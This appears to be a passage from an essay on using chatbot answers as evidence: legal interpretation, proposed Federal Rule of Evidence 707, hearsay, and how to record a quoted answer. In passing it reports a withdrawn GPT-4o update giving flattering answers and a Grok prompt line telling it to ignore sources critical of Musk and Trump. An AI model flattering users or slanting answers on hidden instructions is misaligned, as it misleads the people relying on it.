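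Supporters of the method include the legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who consider language models valuable for finding ordinary meaning. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) sets out the case for using them. Models learn from everyday language and can use context to interpret ambiguous words such as "bat". Dictionaries don't always match what ordinary people understand, and judges lack the time and money to poll the public. Some of the evidence against dictionaries comes from surveys by Kevin Tobia, one of Waldon's co-authors, so people can accept that dictionaries are flawed without turning to chatbots.

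Supporters' strongest argument is the comparison with dictionaries, since a judge has to consult something. But everyone who looks up a word in the same edition of a dictionary sees the same entry, usually with several senses, while a chatbot may give one fluent answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that Newsom's method assumes a single correct meaning. In a hard case, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park, a judge is supposed to weigh several plausible readings and justify choosing one.

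Hidden context can also make a chatbot's answer less useful as evidence. If the chatbot's memory includes that the user is a judge, it may give a lawyer's definition when the judge wants a layperson's. If it searches the web for "landscaping" and "ordinary meaning" today, it may find articles about *Snell* and repeat what Newsom's chatbots answered in 2024, which would give the judge no new evidence about the language.

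### The status of Rule 707

Newsom wanted help with the meaning of words, but in other cases a witness may offer a model's answer as proof of what happened. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, describes a gap in the rules for such evidence in an abstract in the Legal Theory Blog post *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). An expert witness must show that the AI tools behind an opinion are reliable, but no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

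Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap. It covered machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that had been applied reliably. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

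Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the rule. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said it could catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others thought it was too narrow because it covered only output the party admitted came from a machine. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department considered the rule largely pointless because existing rules already apply, while some civil and criminal litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

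In May 2026 the committee responsible for the rule rewrote it but did not send it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new text, which applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

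The draft's explanatory note resembles the instrument view. Its questions include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, a judge should usually find that output unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. An answer copied from a consumer chatbot would be hard to defend on most of these questions.

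Bellin prefers to apply the rules for people's statements to AI. Witnesses generally can't testify to what somebody else told them, because that is hearsay, and he would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Some would still be admissible, because the hearsay rules allow certain second-hand statements. Furman reports the committee's objection that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Asking ChatGPT further questions in court would be a poor substitute, because each question changes the context and the model's explanation of its earlier answer may be a guess.

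Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was still a draft in late 2026. At expert panels on 15 October, speakers struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

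### Three uses of an answer

Rule 707 would not apply to a chatbot's answer quoted only to show that the product gave it. A complete and authentic copy of the conversation is enough for that. The passenger in the Air Canada case had a screenshot, and he didn't need to show that the chatbot was reliable, since his complaint was that it had been wrong.

Showing what a chatbot usually answers takes many runs, from several accounts and with several wordings. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a reporter who tested only the API would have found that the models nearly always recommended Tesla, although most users got lists without it.

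To quote a chatbot's answer as support for a fact about the world, a writer needs to know how often the chatbot gets that kind of question wrong, measured on the same model version and with similar context. Writers almost never know this, and it is simpler to find a reliable page and cite that. If the answer contains a calculation or a proof, the writer can print the steps so that readers can check them without trusting the chatbot.

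A model can sometimes serve as an instrument. Suppose a historian has 10,000 letters, too many to read, and uses a model to sort them by subject. She can draw 200 at random, sort them herself and compare her labels with the model's. If the model got eight wrong, its error rate is 4%, with a Wilson interval of about 2% to 8%. She can publish that figure with her results, and it will hold for the rest of the letters if she used the same model, instructions and settings throughout.

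An answer is weakest as evidence of what a company intended. For instance, a flattering answer from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 reveals little about what the company wanted. A chatbot may also favour a product because of a retrieved page or something the user wrote months ago. Output stating that the chatbot is following instructions needs confirmation because it is a self-report.

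Evidence of intention has to come from people and documents, such as a published system prompt with its history of changes, internal messages, or a statement by someone who was there. Even a genuine instruction may not show what the company intended. An employee may have added the line in Grok's prompt about ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump without approval, in which case it shows only what that employee wanted. A consistent bias across many accounts would still be a good reason to ask the company for an explanation.

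### The minimal record

Readers can judge a quoted answer better if the writer records how they got it. The last column of this table shows how little of that information remains for the "no" about OpenAI's API.

| Record | Why it matters | The "no" of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An app and an API add different hidden text | ChatGPT |
| Model version | Versions can give opposite answers | Unknown |
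| Date | Companies change models and prompts without changing their names | March, day unknown |
| Settings | Reasoning effort and web search can change an answer | Unknown |
| Full conversation, with any files and links | Earlier messages may have produced the answer | Unknown beyond the question and answer |
| Memory on or off | Stored facts may have entered the context | Unknown |
| Known instructions | They may favour one answer | Unknown |
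| Number of runs, and all results | One answer may be a rare one | One run, one "no" |

When something is hidden, as the system prompt usually is, the writer should record it as "unknown" so that readers can see which explanations for the answer remain possible. A saved copy of the conversation is safer than a link alone.

A lawsuit over a factory explosion in Houston shows why readers need the whole conversation. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes how an engineer 3M had hired as an expert handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history in the middle of his deposition. One request was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault," which nobody could have learned from the finished report. The jury later gave 3M 30% of the blame, though there is no way to tell how much the chat history influenced the verdict.

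In a separate case against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered the other side to produce the prompts its expert used to narrow down a large set of documents, because they were part of the expert's method. By early December that order was on hold while another judge reviewed it. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes an Ontario proposal that would go further, requiring disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Parties can save their own prompts, but they will mostly depend on what the developer has published about training methods.

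The number of runs matters because a writer can choose which answer to quote. If a chatbot gives an embarrassing answer 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting it at least once. A screenshot of that answer would be authentic but give a false impression of the product, unless the writer also reported the other 19 answers.

The record for most quotations fits in a footnote. Here is an invented example for the colleagues' question: "ChatGPT, GPT-6 Sol, Instant, paid account, 5 October 2026; web search off, memory off, no personal instructions, system prompt unknown; asked 20 times in new chats, 14 'no', 5 'yes', 1 unclear; all transcripts in the appendix."
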